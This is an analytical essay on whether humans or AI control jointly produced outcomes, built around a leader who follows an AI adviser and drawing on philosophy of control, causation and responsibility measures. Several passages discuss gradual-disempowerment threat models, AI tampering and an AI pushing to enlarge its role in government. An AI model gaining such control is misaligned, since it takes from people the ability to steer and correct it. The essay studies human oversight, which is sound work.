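# Is there always a fact about who controls an outcome that humans and AI produce together?

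## What are we asking when we ask who controls a joint outcome?

A joint outcome is one to which both people and AI systems contributed, such as a diagnosis that a doctor reaches with the help of an image classifier, or a law that a language model drafts and a minister signs. Regulators, researchers and forecasters may want to know whether the people or the AI controlled such an outcome. But "in control" may well be like "tall", which has borderline cases where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. If so, the question may sometimes lack the kind of answer that "who won the election?" has, which can be found by counting the votes.

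Suppose a head of government decides 1,000 matters a year, such as appointments, licences, budget lines and replies to other governments. An AI system recommends yes or no on each, and she follows its recommendation 90 percent of the time. She can refuse any recommendation without giving a reason. Who controls the decisions?

One could say that the leader controls the outcome, because no decision takes effect without her, or that the AI does, because its recommendations alone are enough to predict her decisions well. Recent work on human oversight gives some support to each answer. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of the roles people play in running AI systems, considers a supervisor who watches a system and deliberately does not step in. It counts this supervisor as contributing because she would have vetoed a defective output, though that holds only if she would have noticed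 the defect. The case for the leader is stronger, because her system produces no decision until she acts. In support of the other answer, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a person can remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes her judgment by shifting her attention and confidence. The figure of 90 percent doesn't settle which answer is right, because a leader who studied every file alone could agree with a good adviser that often.

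### Why the question came up

In the classic story of AI takeover, the question hardly arises, because people are in charge until AI systems seize power from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a different way people could lose control in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's labour and thinking, which pushes them to serve people even when nobody is steering. As AI replaces people in more of the work, the systems depend on people less, and people also become less able to steer them.

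This can happen without AI systems plotting it. Firms and states hand tasks to AI because they would otherwise fall behind rivals that do. In the political part of this scenario, politicians still "ostensibly" make the decisions, but they turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. The leader with her 1,000 matters is one small part of this handover. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, likewise describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent behind it and no defining event.

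If AI systems take control gradually rather than in a single day, there will be a long period during which someone has to say who is in control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest, for instance, tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions "made primarily by AI systems". To compute that fraction, we must be able to tell which decisions those are.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind contain only feedback that speeds up the transfer of power to AI, and leave out the people who would organise, fight over AI and perhaps reverse its spread. This is a fair objection to the forecast, but it does little to remove the sorting problem, because a society that hands power over, takes some of it back and hands it over again spends more time between human and AI control.

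### What "control" means

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who write at length about losing control seldom say what control is. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal here is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. It must be plausibly attainable, which rules out travelling faster than light, and it must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting the sun to come up. Luck does not count as reliability, so a person who wins the lottery without cheating was not in control of winning it.

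Chin and colleagues call whatever sets the goals an "entity" and whatever the entity uses to achieve them a "system". A person, a company or a country can be an entity. A system can be as simple as a thermostat or as complicated as a fleet of trucks with its drivers. An AI can be either one, or both at once, so in the running case we have to decide how to classify the AI that advises the leader. If it has no goals of its own, it is part of her system and cannot be in control of anything, however often she follows its advice. (Its makers might be, if they built it to serve their goals.) If it steadily pushes towards some end, such as enlarging its own role in government, it becomes a candidate for control. They do not require consciousness, only "sufficient" goal-directed behaviour, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

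Chin and colleagues hold that an entity needs four things to be in control. It must be able to set goals and replace them when they fail. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs its plans, and the goals of its subordinate parts must not conflict too much with its own. The leader's right to refuse gives her little of this. It lets her intervene, but that helps only if she can sense which recommendations to refuse. Chin and colleagues also distinguish the capacity a system has from the capacity it will actually exercise, and they hold that only the second counts. So although the leader can refuse all 1,000 recommendations, her control depends on whether she would refuse the bad ones.

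Under the definition, control is relative both to who is meant and to the level of the goal. Chin and colleagues explain the second point with a delivery company, which can be in control of getting parcels to their addresses on time without controlling how each driver handles the truck. An entity can therefore be in control of a goal but not of one of its sub-goals, or the reverse. In their starker example, some surviving passengers of the Titanic lost control of arriving on time with their luggage but kept control of staying alive and reaching America.

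Whether humans are in control can depend on which humans we mean. A driver who steals the truck and its load is in control, but the company that sent him out is not. Similarly, if the leader gets what she wants from the 1,000 decisions but her millions of voters do not, "humans are in control" is true only of her.

Humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, so showing that the leader doesn't control an outcome doesn't show that the AI does. AI can make the world harder to handle, as when courts receive fake evidence that takes almost no effort to generate and a great deal to check. Several parties can also lose control together. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies account for 88 percent of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces, so a failure at one of them could disrupt many firms at once. In the leader's case, lobbyists might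 use AI to send her office so many plausible petitions that neither she nor her AI adviser can tell which ones reflect a real need. She would still decide 1,000 matters that year, but nobody would reliably achieve anything through those decisions.

### Five different troubles

When people cannot agree on who controls the leader's decisions, it helps to ask what would end the disagreement.

Sometimes we don't know who controls an outcome because we are missing a fact. Suppose the leader writes down her own yes or no on every matter before she reads the AI's recommendation, then locks the notes in a safe. The notes might show that nearly every time her decision matched the recommendation, she had already reached the same answer on her own, or that she had kept changing her mind after reading it. Outsiders can't tell which, but there is an answer, and reading the notes would bring them much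 closer to it.

Suppose everyone has read the notes, and two of the leader's ministers still disagree about who controls the decisions. One means by "control" the legal authority to decide, while the other means the power to shape what gets decided. The question is ambiguous, and scholars also use the word in different senses. Chin and colleagues quote a military definition, in which control is the authority a commander exercises over subordinate organisations, and an engineering one, in which controlling something means manipulating an input to get the desired output. The leader controls all 1,000 decisions in the military sense, but someone who can quietly alter the recommendations has a strong claim to control them in the engineering sense. Once the ministers say which sense they mean, they may have nothing left to disagree about.

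In a third version, the leader sets the aims for the year, say shorter hospital queues without new debt, and the AI's recommendations settle almost everything about how to reach them, down to which hospital gets a new wing. The queues shorten and the debt does not grow. She controls the queues but has hardly any control over where the new wing goes. This is partial control, meaning control over some aspects or stages of an outcome and not others. It is a mistake to ask whether she controls "the decisions" as if they were one thing. The answer depends on which level or outcome we mean, and if we split the question up accordingly, each smaller question can have a good answer.

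Splitting does not always help. Suppose we consider only export licences and a single goal, keeping dangerous goods in the country. In her first year the leader reads every file and catches nearly all the AI's bad recommendations. Each year after that she reads a little less and catches fewer. The observers have all the facts, use "control" in one sense, and are talking about one goal. Her degree of control has changed, that is, how much control she has over a stated outcome across a stated range of circumstances. It is better here to ask how much control she has than whether she has it, because a yes-or-no answer leaves out most of what an observer knows.

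The last difficulty can remain even when the others are resolved. For one of the leader's middle years, the observers have the complete record, including what she would have done on each licence if the AI had recommended the opposite. They have adopted Chin and colleagues' definition and agree on how many bad recommendations she catches, but some say that she reliably achieves her goal and others say that she does not. It is hard to see what they could still find out. Chin and colleagues deliberately set no general standard for "reliably"; they leave it to the context and to whoever sets the goal. If neither the context nor the leader has supplied a standard, perhaps no fact settles whether she controls the licences. That would be indeterminacy, the absence of a fact that settles a question, rather than ignorance of such a fact. But some philosophers hold that even vague words have sharp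 boundaries that nobody can discover, and on their view the observers are ignorant of the answer.

Real disputes usually mix several of these. Indeterminacy is best diagnosed last, because missing records or an ambiguous word can produce the same stalemate.

### Three positions and how they combine

On a determinate view, there is always a definite answer to who controlled a joint outcome, once we specify whose control is at issue and over which goal. The answer can be "human", "AI", "both" or, as after the flood of petitions, "neither".

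On a graded view, the basic facts are about how much control each party has, and naming a controller is a rough summary of those facts. This view is common in research on human oversight. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey study, notes that researchers often describe control on a spectrum from full human control to full AI autonomy, with AI-assisted human decisions and human-supervised AI decisions in between.

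An indeterminate view holds that for some joint outcomes no fact settles who was in control, even after every clarification. All three views can allow for hybrid outcomes, where neither "humans controlled it" nor "AI controlled it" clearly fits, but they disagree about why.

These positions are more compatible than their names suggest. Everyone has a definite height, and a fairground ride's minimum height settles who may ride, but there may still be no fact about whether a man of middling height is tall. Someone could likewise hold that the amount of control is always definite, that a rule can settle who counts as in control where people need a verdict, and that without such a rule some cases have no verdict.

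Chin and colleagues already combine two of the positions. They write that control is not a binary state. Yet when they put their account into notation, they use a function that takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and returns one of two values:

*f*(*g*, *s*) ∈ {yes, no}

An entity controls *g* if it has some system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. "Yes" means that the entity has a reasonable chance of attaining the goal and that the system has a high chance of delivering it. For the leader, *f* can return "yes" for shorter queues and "no" for choosing where the new wing goes. These chances vary by degree, but *f* returns only "yes" or "no". The notation sets no threshold for a "high chance", which leaves room for the indeterminate view.

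The only two claims that contradict each other are that every properly specified question about control has an answer and that some have none. One convincing example would refute the first claim, and the leader's middle years with the export licences may be one.

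## Does control come in degrees?

The leader who reads fewer export-licence files each year seems to have a little less control each year. To say how much she has left, we need to know what control is. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd gives the most explicit answer in *The contours of control* (2013). He complained that philosophers kept describing special kinds of control, such as managerial or attentional control, without defining control itself. On his view, control is success that the agent could repeat. This matches one half of Chin and colleagues' definition, reliably achieving goals, and mostly leaves aside the other half, setting them.

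### Success that could be repeated

Shepherd's example is a hopeless baseball player called Frankie. During practice, his coach puts the ball on a stand in front of him, and Frankie hits the stand more often than the ball. Then, in a real game, he shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. He intends to hit one and his swing causes it, so he succeeds completely. But he doesn't control the home run, because he is lucky.

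To see how lucky Frankie was, we can keep his intention the same and change everything else slightly. The ball might come in one mile per hour faster or an inch higher, or his arms might be a bit more tired. In nearly all these cases he misses. An agent with control would still do what she meant to do despite such changes.

Shepherd turns this into a measure. An agent's degree of control with respect to an intention is the fraction of circumstances in which she succeeds, out of a large and well-selected set of possible circumstances in which she has that intention and tries to carry it out. She succeeds when the result matches the intention closely enough, by a standard chosen beforehand.

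His example is Bill, who throws a dart at the bullseye in 100 circumstances. Bill hits it 11 times, so his degree of control at perfect accuracy is 0.11. He lands within one inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his degrees of control at those tolerances are 0.46 and 0.82. The three figures are compatible because each uses a different standard of accuracy. The question "How much control does Bill have over the dart?" has an answer only once someone specifies how close is close enough, but that answer is exact.

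The measure describes the control an agent has, and a single result is poor evidence of that. Shepherd compares two shots by a basketball player who wants the ball to drop through without touching the rim. One hits the back of the rim, grazes the top of the backboard and falls in. The other comes closer to a clean shot but rolls out. An odd bounce produced the score, so he denies that she exercised more control over the shot that went in. By the same reasoning, we learn little about the leader's control over exports from one dangerous shipment that she stopped.

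Shepherd also lets us measure control over a goal instead of an intention. Professional and amateur darts players may both want to hit the triple twenty, but the professional has a more detailed plan for doing it, so strictly speaking they have different intentions. Similarly, a minister and an AI could both aim to shorten hospital queues through entirely different plans, and we could still compare how often each would succeed.

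### Which circumstances count?

The weak point in Shepherd's account is the phrase "well-selected". He counts a set of circumstances as well selected if it yields an interesting measure of the agent's control. He adds that the set must be large, and that we must settle in some principled way what powers the agent has throughout. These requirements leave much of the choice of circumstances open. Nic, another of his basketball players, makes 91 percent of his free throws, yet he misses with the game at stake and the crowd screaming. A set of quiet practice sessions would give him a different score for control than a set of tense final seconds. An amateur darts player may also do well in his own pub with his own darts and badly anywhere else.

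The choice can matter even more when an AI does part of the work. Suppose exporters try to ship 100 dangerous consignments a year. In an ordinary year, the AI recommends refusing 96 of them and wrongly recommends approving 4. The leader follows every refusal and catches half the mistakes, so 98 consignments stay in the country. Now suppose someone has tampered with the AI, so it recommends approving all 100. If she still catches half the mistakes, only 50 stay. She is as attentive as before, but her degree of control is 0.98 across ordinary years and 0.50 across years with tampering.

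Is 0.98 or 0.50 her real degree of control? Shepherd thinks talk of an agent's "total control" does not refer to anything precise. When people say Bill has more control than Fred, they usually assume normal circumstances without saying so.

The argument so far shows only that degrees of control are relative to the circumstances considered, which doesn't make them arbitrary. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and both are real. Likewise, a civil servant planning next year's staffing has good reason to ask about control in ordinary years, and a security agency has good reason to ask about control under tampering. Once they specify the circumstances, they can be wrong about the degree of control.

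A single score for everything that might happen is harder to settle, because it depends on the mix of years in the set. If the set contains nine ordinary years for every year with tampering, the leader scores about 0.93. If it contains equal numbers of each, she scores 0.74. Records might show how common tampering is, but for a new kind of AI system there may be no records, and it is hard to see what would make one mixture correct. It is more honest to report separate scores for ordinary years and years with tampering.

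Shepherd defends a later version of the account in a book that Frost, Paul and Shepherd (2021) debate in *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency*. Kim Frost objects that a success rate only measures how often an agent succeeds and doesn't identify what is responsible for the successes. Shepherd largely accepts this description and says that he sees most clearly at that level of theory.

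For joint outcomes this is a serious limitation. A leader who studies every file and a leader who signs whatever her AI gives her might both keep 98 consignments in the country. Their scores would differ if we included the years with tampering, because the one who just signs would then stop nothing. So we can partly answer Frost by choosing circumstances in which the AI goes wrong. But if we look only at years in which the AI works well, the measure gives the two leaders equal control, which seems mistaken.

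Sarah Paul's objection concerns successes that come too easily. In a well-known example, a climber wants to let go of the rope that holds another man, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. Most philosophers say he lost control of his hand. Paul points out that almost any movement would have dropped the rope, so he would have succeeded in nearly all circumstances. Shepherd accepts that a truly easy success can count as properly caused by the agent's plan. He thinks the climber looks different to us because we compare his slip with a more deliberate way of letting go.

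Chin and colleagues handle at least the extreme cases better, because they require that a goal not be a foregone conclusion. If no foreign buyer wanted the dangerous goods, the goods would stay in the country whatever the leader signed, so she would deserve no credit for keeping them there.

### More control of one kind, less of another

A success rate is a single number, but people often compare control in more than one respect. Kearns, in *Control*, a one-page summary of his view, says that an agent controls a state of affairs to the degree that her wanting or intending it makes it probable, provided that her wanting or intending it also causes it in the right way. He distinguishes three ways control over an object can vary. Effectiveness is how reliably the agent produces what she is trying to produce. Fineness is how small and exact the changes she can make are. Extent is how many facts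 about the object she controls. Kearns's example is a tightrope walker, whose control over his own body and the rope is high in all three respects.

For most of us, unlike the tightrope walker, the three can vary separately. Suppose the leader can run her country's 200 hospitals in either of two ways. She can give an AI system a target for the average wait and let it divide the money. The wait then comes within a week of her target in 95 of 100 possible years, but she has no say in what any particular hospital gets. Or she can divide the money herself and use the AI only to forecast the effects. She then sets all 200 budgets, but the wait comes within a week of her target in only 60 of the 100 years.

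Her control over the wait is more effective if the AI divides the money, but her control has greater extent if she divides it herself. Fineness is the same either way, since both figures allow an error of a week. If she ran for office on waiting times, she may well say that letting the AI divide the money gives her more control over the hospitals, but a town that is afraid of losing its hospital will want her to keep the budgets.

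Control here has only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of arrangements and leaves others unranked. An arrangement that hit the target in 97 years and also let her set all 200 budgets would give her more control than either of the other two, but there may be no answer to which of those two gives her more. This is different from a tie. If they gave her exactly equal control, any small improvement to one would put it ahead, but raising the AI's record from 95 years to 96 would hardly convince someone who had been unable to choose.

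Bill's darts can produce the same result even when the object of control stays the same. Suppose Fred hits the bullseye 20 times in 100, lands within one inch of it 40 times and within five inches 70 times. He has more control than Bill if the standard is hitting the bullseye, but less if it is landing within one inch or within five.

The gaps in the ranking disappear if we ask a narrower question. Once we fix the goal, the accuracy and the circumstances, degrees of control are numbers, so we can always compare them. For keeping the average wait within a week of the target, 95 is a greater degree of control than 60. Only broader claims, such as that an arrangement gives people "more control over the health service", may be neither true nor false.

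### If causation has no degrees

Shepherd and Kearns both make causation part of control. The tightrope walker controls his crossing only if his intention causes it. Some philosophers deny that one thing can be more of a cause than another, and if they are right, perhaps control cannot come in degrees either.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, concede part of this. They write that being a cause is like being pregnant, in that it does not come in degrees. But they think an action's overall contribution can be larger or smaller. On the test they borrow from legal theory, an action is a cause if some group of actions that actually took place was enough for the outcome and would not have been enough without it. One action can be needed in more of these groups than another, and so contribute more.

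Braham and van Hees imagine a committee of five that passes a proposal if the first member votes for it, or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote for it. The first member's vote is needed in 11 of the groups that are large enough or placed well enough to pass the proposal, and each other member's vote is needed in 3, so by this count the first member contributed more. But if we count only groups in which every vote is needed, the first member belongs to one group and each of the others still belongs to 3, which reverses the ranking. Braham and van Hees reject this second count because the first member can do alone what the others can only do together.

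Alex Kaiserman also holds that causal contribution, rather than causation itself, comes in degrees. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, explain his view with the example of Alice and Bob, who together surround a tree. Alice can't surround it more than Bob does, since neither surrounds it alone, but she can contribute more to the surrounding. Similarly, several events together cause an outcome, and some contribute more to it than others.

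Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, thinks that causes only seem to contribute to an outcome in different degrees. She imagines a cook who makes a dish with black beans and cilantro. The beans make up most of the dish, but any other beans would have done. There is only a little cilantro, but no other herb would have given the dish its taste. The beans contributed more if we measure how close a cause comes to being enough for the result, but the cilantro contributed more if we measure how close it comes to being indispensable. Sartorio argues that nothing could settle which contributed more all things considered, and that the question makes no sense. Outcomes that humans and AI produce together can have the same structure. For example, an AI system might write all 300 pages of a bill that several other systems could have written equally well, while the minister adds a signature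 that nobody else could have supplied.

Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, replies that this conclusion is premature. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which actions are right, but hardly anyone infers that rightness is an illusion. He also thinks that denying degrees would mean giving up too much. Historians ask whether nationalism was more of a cause of the First World War than militarism, and courts may need to know whether the rain or the driver's drunkenness was the main cause of a crash. If Suzy pours seven gallons into a tank that needs ten, and Timmy pours the other three, it seems obvious that Suzy contributed more, even though both contributions were needed to fill the tank.

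Demirtas is right that two conflicting measures don't prove there is nothing to measure, though his comparison with ethics is not quite fair to Sartorio. If a utilitarian and a Kantian disagree about whether a particular lie was wrong, they can't both be right. But the two facts about the bean dish are both true, and a cook who knows both isn't missing anything about how the dish came about.

Building on this, Baron and colleagues suggest that whenever someone says X was more of a cause than Y, we should ask what makes it so and state that directly. If one factory put more poison in the lake, we can say that it caused more pollution, and we do not also need to call it more of a cause. Similarly, we can say that Suzy supplied more water. The historians and the courts could still ask their questions, but they would have to say what they were comparing.

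Denying that causation comes in degrees would change very little about control. Kearns's definition requires that the agent's intention cause the outcome, which can be a yes-or-no matter, and that it make the outcome probable, which comes in degrees. Shepherd's degrees of control are success rates. Neither account requires one cause to be more of a cause than another. We would have to give up a certain kind of claim about single cases, such as that the AI was 70 percent of the cause of a particular export licence, unless the 70 percent stands for something else we can specify, such as a share of the pages drafted.

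Baron and colleagues make a further argument that does apply to control. They compare "more of a cause" to "healthier", which depends on blood pressure, cholesterol, lungs and much else. An overall ranking has to combine the rankings on all these dimensions, and they apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 about combining voters' preferences. With at least three things to rank, no method can always produce a complete overall ranking and also meet three modest conditions. First, if one thing is ahead on every dimension, it must be ahead overall. Second, the order of any two things must depend only on how those two compare on each dimension. Third, no single dimension may decide every case.

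The same argument applies to effectiveness, fineness and extent, so we should not expect a complete ranking of arrangements by overall control. A weighted average would avoid the theorem, because it uses how far apart the arrangements are on each dimension as well as their order. But then someone has to decide how many points of reliability setting one more hospital's budget is worth. Baron and colleagues think that an incomplete ranking rules out degrees of causation, because we are supposed to be able to use them to judge who is more responsible overall. It need not rule out degrees of control, because for a single stated goal we can still rank every pair of arrangements by success rate.

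### A line on a scale

Even if control comes in degrees, someone can still simply be in control or not. Demirtas notes that a belief can be more or less justified and still be either justified or not. Height also comes in degrees, but a fairground ride can have a minimum height for riders. A minimum of 1.2 metres works as a rule even if the operator had a good reason to choose roughly that height, such as the size of the harness, but no reason to prefer it to 1.21 metres.

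Sometimes nobody has set a threshold for how much control is enough. Shepherd holds that an action is intentional only if the agent has enough control, and that what counts as enough depends on the activity. He agrees with other philosophers that the boundary is often vague. Frost and colleagues discuss a story from Shepherd's book about the end of his last high-school basketball game, when a nervous opponent with his back to the basket awkwardly flipped the ball up and scored the winning basket. Frost and Shepherd agree that the shot would nearly always have missed. Frost says the player still scored intentionally, because he knew where the basket was and threw the ball at it. Shepherd says the player had too little control to score intentionally. Measuring his control more exactly would not settle the disagreement, because they already agree on roughly how much he had and disagree about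 whether it was enough.

Drawing a line does not require a complete ranking either. A ride can have both a minimum height and a weight limit, which together determine who may ride without anyone ranking all the visitors by how fit they are to ride. A government could treat the export licences similarly, counting the leader as in control only if she keeps back at least 95 of 100 dangerous consignments in ordinary years and at least 80 when someone has tampered with the AI. If she kept back 98 and 50, she would fail, and nobody would need to decide how to combine the two numbers.

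## Can the human share and the AI share be measured?

We can use a threshold such as 95 dangerous consignments in 100 to judge whether the leader achieves her goal often enough, but not to measure how much of the deciding she does and how much her AI does. Engineers and computer scientists have written formulas that divide an outcome between people and machines. Most measure causal responsibility, which is how much a party's actions contributed to an outcome, apart from blame or legal liability. Causal responsibility is not the same as control, but Douer and Meyer (2018) connect the two in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They assume that people have meaningful control over a system only if they have some causal responsibility for what it does.

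### How hard the outcome is to guess

Douer and Meyer's measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses how hard it is to guess something. Nobody can predict a fair coin better than chance, and its entropy is 1 bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, because there is nothing to guess. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten comes in between, at 0.47 bits. In general, if the possible results have probabilities *p*, the entropy is the following sum over all of them:

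*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The human share is then

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the outcome and *Y* is the machine's output. *H*(*Z*) is how hard the outcome is to guess for someone who knows nothing about the particular case, and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is how hard it still is after seeing the machine's output. The human share is 0 if the output completely determines the outcome and 1 if the output is no help in guessing it.

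Suppose the leader's AI recommends yes on half of her 1,000 matters and no on the other half, and she departs from it on 10 percent of each kind. (Douer and Meyer discuss no such case. All the figures for the leader are illustrations worked out here, by applying published formulas to invented numbers.) Half of the matters end in yes, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Someone who has seen the recommendation is like someone betting on the bent coin, because the decision matches it nine times in ten:

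*H*(*Z*|*Y*) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47

The leader's share is therefore 0.47, and the AI's is 0.53. If she rejects only 1 percent of the AI's recommendations, her share is 0.08. Her share is much larger than her rejection rate because an observer can't tell in advance which recommendations she will reject.

The formula assumes that the joint statistics of the human and the machine stay stable over time. Suppose the leader departs from the AI on 19 percent of matters in the first half of the year and on 1 percent in the second. Her share is 0.70 in the first half and 0.08 in the second. If we pool the whole year, we get a departure rate of 10 percent and a share of 0.47, which describes neither half.

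The formula also assumes that we know how often each combination of recommendation and decision occurs. We need these frequencies because the leader's share depends on the mix of cases as well as on her habits. If the AI recommended yes on 95 percent of matters and she still rejected 10 percent of its yes recommendations and 10 percent of its no recommendations, her share would be 0.80 instead of 0.47. The decisions would be easier to predict, so her rejections would account for a larger fraction of the uncertainty about what she would decide.

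The formula also doesn't separate judgement from chance. A leader might pick 200 files at random, decide each by tossing a coin, and sign whatever the AI recommends on the other 800. About half of her tosses would agree with the AI, so she would depart from it on about 10 percent of each kind of file. Her share would be 0.47, the same as if she had read every file and disagreed just as often for good reasons. A leader who always did the opposite of what the AI recommended would have a share of 0, because the recommendation would predict her decision perfectly.

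### Why the final word can count for little

In their own example, Douer and Meyer mostly avoid the problem of the coin by assuming that the person is rational and makes the best use of her information. The example is a weapon system that detects objects and classifies each as a target or as something that resembles one. The operator sees this classification and has another source of information, perhaps a camera if the machine uses radar. She can overrule either classification, so she always makes the final decision.

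Douer and Meyer describe the operator and the machine by their sensitivity, meaning how well each can tell targets from other objects. A rational operator relies more on whichever is more sensitive, so her share falls below 20 percent when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice hers, and is close to 0 when it is more than three times hers. When the two are equally sensitive, her share is between 40 and 60 percent if both are good. It is between 60 and 80 percent if both are poor, because a poor machine gives her little reason to change her mind.

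The operator's share can rise if she and the machine's designers weigh the possible mistakes very differently, because she then has reason to discount the machine's advice even if it is more sensitive than she is. In one set of calculations, where the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator, this disagreement raised her share from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. Leaving aside time pressure, her share was the same whether an attack needed her approval or went ahead unless she stopped it. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading, because the human may contribute very little.

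*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) calculates that an operator's share at a dairy in Israel is exactly 0. An alarm goes off when a milk tank is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. The alarm is right 99.975 percent of the time. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and walking over to check an empty one costs 750. Even when the operator believes there is milk left, the chance that the tank is empty is 99.775 percent, so checking costs about 748 shekels on average and flushing about 11. He should therefore always flush when the alarm goes off, so the alarm determines what he does.

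The operator could still have climbed the ladder and looked into the tank, and on the rare day of a false alarm he would have saved the milk. The 0 means that a sensible operator adds nothing to the alarm, which is useful to know if you are designing the control room. It doesn't mean that he was unable to change the outcome. (His managers held him fully responsible, and laboratory experiments have compared the formula with how responsible people feel.)

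### Nobody owns the agreement

Douer and Meyer's formula credits the machine with everything its output predicts and the human with the rest. We could instead count the human first. The leader's choice is the decision, so once we know her choice, no uncertainty about the decision remains. Her share is then 1.00 and the AI's is 0.

The two answers differ because the leader and the AI usually agree. There is 1 bit of uncertainty about a decision. We can learn 0.47 bits only from the leader's choice, and the other 0.53 from either her choice or the AI's recommendation. Only a convention can assign this shared information to the human or the AI. Douer and Meyer count only the information unique to the human as the human share.

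In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a more even-handed convention for dividing a group's gains among its members. We add the parties one at a time, note how much each contributes when it joins, and average each party's contributions over all possible orders. With two parties there are only two orders, so the leader's share is the average of 0.47 and 1.00, which is 0.73, and the AI's share is 0.27. Douer and Meyer don't make this calculation, which is also an illustration worked out for this report.

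| How often the leader departs from the AI | Her share, AI counted first | Her share, leader counted first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 percent | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Never | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Averaging isn't correct just because it treats the two parties alike. It gives half the credit to a leader who copies every recommendation without reading it, and few people would accept that as a description of what she did.

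The AI's recommendation may come first in time without changing anything, so its timing isn't a good reason to count it first. We could check whether it changed anything by reading the notes in the leader's safe, which record the answers she reached before reading the AI's. If the two sets of answers match, it seems wrong to credit the agreement to the AI. If the notes show that she had no opinion until she read its advice, it seems right. If they show that she was leaning towards an answer and the advice made her sure, either her leaning or the advice might have been enough. With more facts, we can therefore assign some of the shared information, but we would still need a convention for cases like the last one.

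Shapley's method can also divide responsibility for failing to prevent something. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine two self-driving cars that approach a junction in the snow. Neither brakes, so they crash. Braking would have failed to stop the first car with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so if both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

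The first car's failure to brake raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.60 if the second car brakes, and from 0.20 to 1 if it doesn't. The average of these two increases, 0.48 and 0.80, is 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The first car's figure is higher because its brakes would have reduced the risk more. The two figures add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because a risk of 0.12 would have remained even if both cars had braked.

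Here the party with more power to prevent the crash gets the larger share, whereas Douer and Meyer give the human a larger share when her actions are harder to predict from the machine's. A leader who always follows her AI's recommendations has a share of 0 on their formula, even though she could have refused every licence she signed.

### Counting votes

For a single decision whose circumstances we fully know, there is a simpler measure. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, a paper that dates back to 2004, define a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

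1 / (*N* + 1)

A party's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that party did. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters have to switch before one voter's choice matters, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six majority voters could have reversed the result alone, so each has a degree of 1.

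These degrees needn't add up to 1, so they are not shares. In the 6–5 vote they add up to 6. Suppose a leader always follows her AI's recommendations, and she signs a licence that it recommended. The licence depended on her signature and, given her habit, also on the recommendation, so she and the AI each have a degree of 1, and it would be wrong to say that each did half.

A backup also lowers the score of a party that did all the work. In a standard example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have. Chockler and Halpern count her as the only cause, but her degree of responsibility is 1/2 because the result depends on her throw only if Billy's is removed. Likewise, if one AI system drafts a bill while a second stands ready to draft it, the first has a degree of 1/2 even though it wrote every word.

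The result can also depend on which changes we allow. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern considers one voter who controls 1,000 votes and another who controls a single vote, both for the same candidate. If the first voter can split her votes evenly, the second voter's choice could matter, and his degree of responsibility is 1/2. If she has to cast them all the same way, his vote can never matter, so his degree is 0. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) generalises the measure with adjustable weights, so the same events can yield different degrees under different weights. Chockler and Halpern warn that their definition leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, so it can't settle moral responsibility.

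Political scientists have long used power indices to measure something closer to a share, which is how often a voter can decide the outcome under a given set of rules. Suppose the leader lets a committee decide on export licences, and each approval needs three votes. A person has two votes, and two AI systems have one each.

The Shapley-Shubik index lines up the members in every possible order and finds the member whose votes bring the total to at least three. There are six orders, and the person is that member in the four where she doesn't come first. Her power is 4/6, or 0.67. The Banzhaf index lists the groups that can approve a licence and counts the members each group needs to reach three votes. The three such groups are the person with one AI, the person with the other AI, and all three together. All three need the person, and each AI is needed in only one, so she accounts for three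 of the five cases. Her power is 3/5, or 0.60.

The person has a much higher score than either AI on both indices. But if a law required people to hold at least two-thirds of the power on such committees, this committee would comply under one index and break the law under the other. The committee's rules don't specify which index to use.

Both calculations also treat the two AI systems as independent. If they are copies of the same model and always vote the same way, they act as one member with two votes. The person and the AI systems then can't approve anything without each other, so her power is 0.50 on either index, even though the number of seats and votes hasn't changed.

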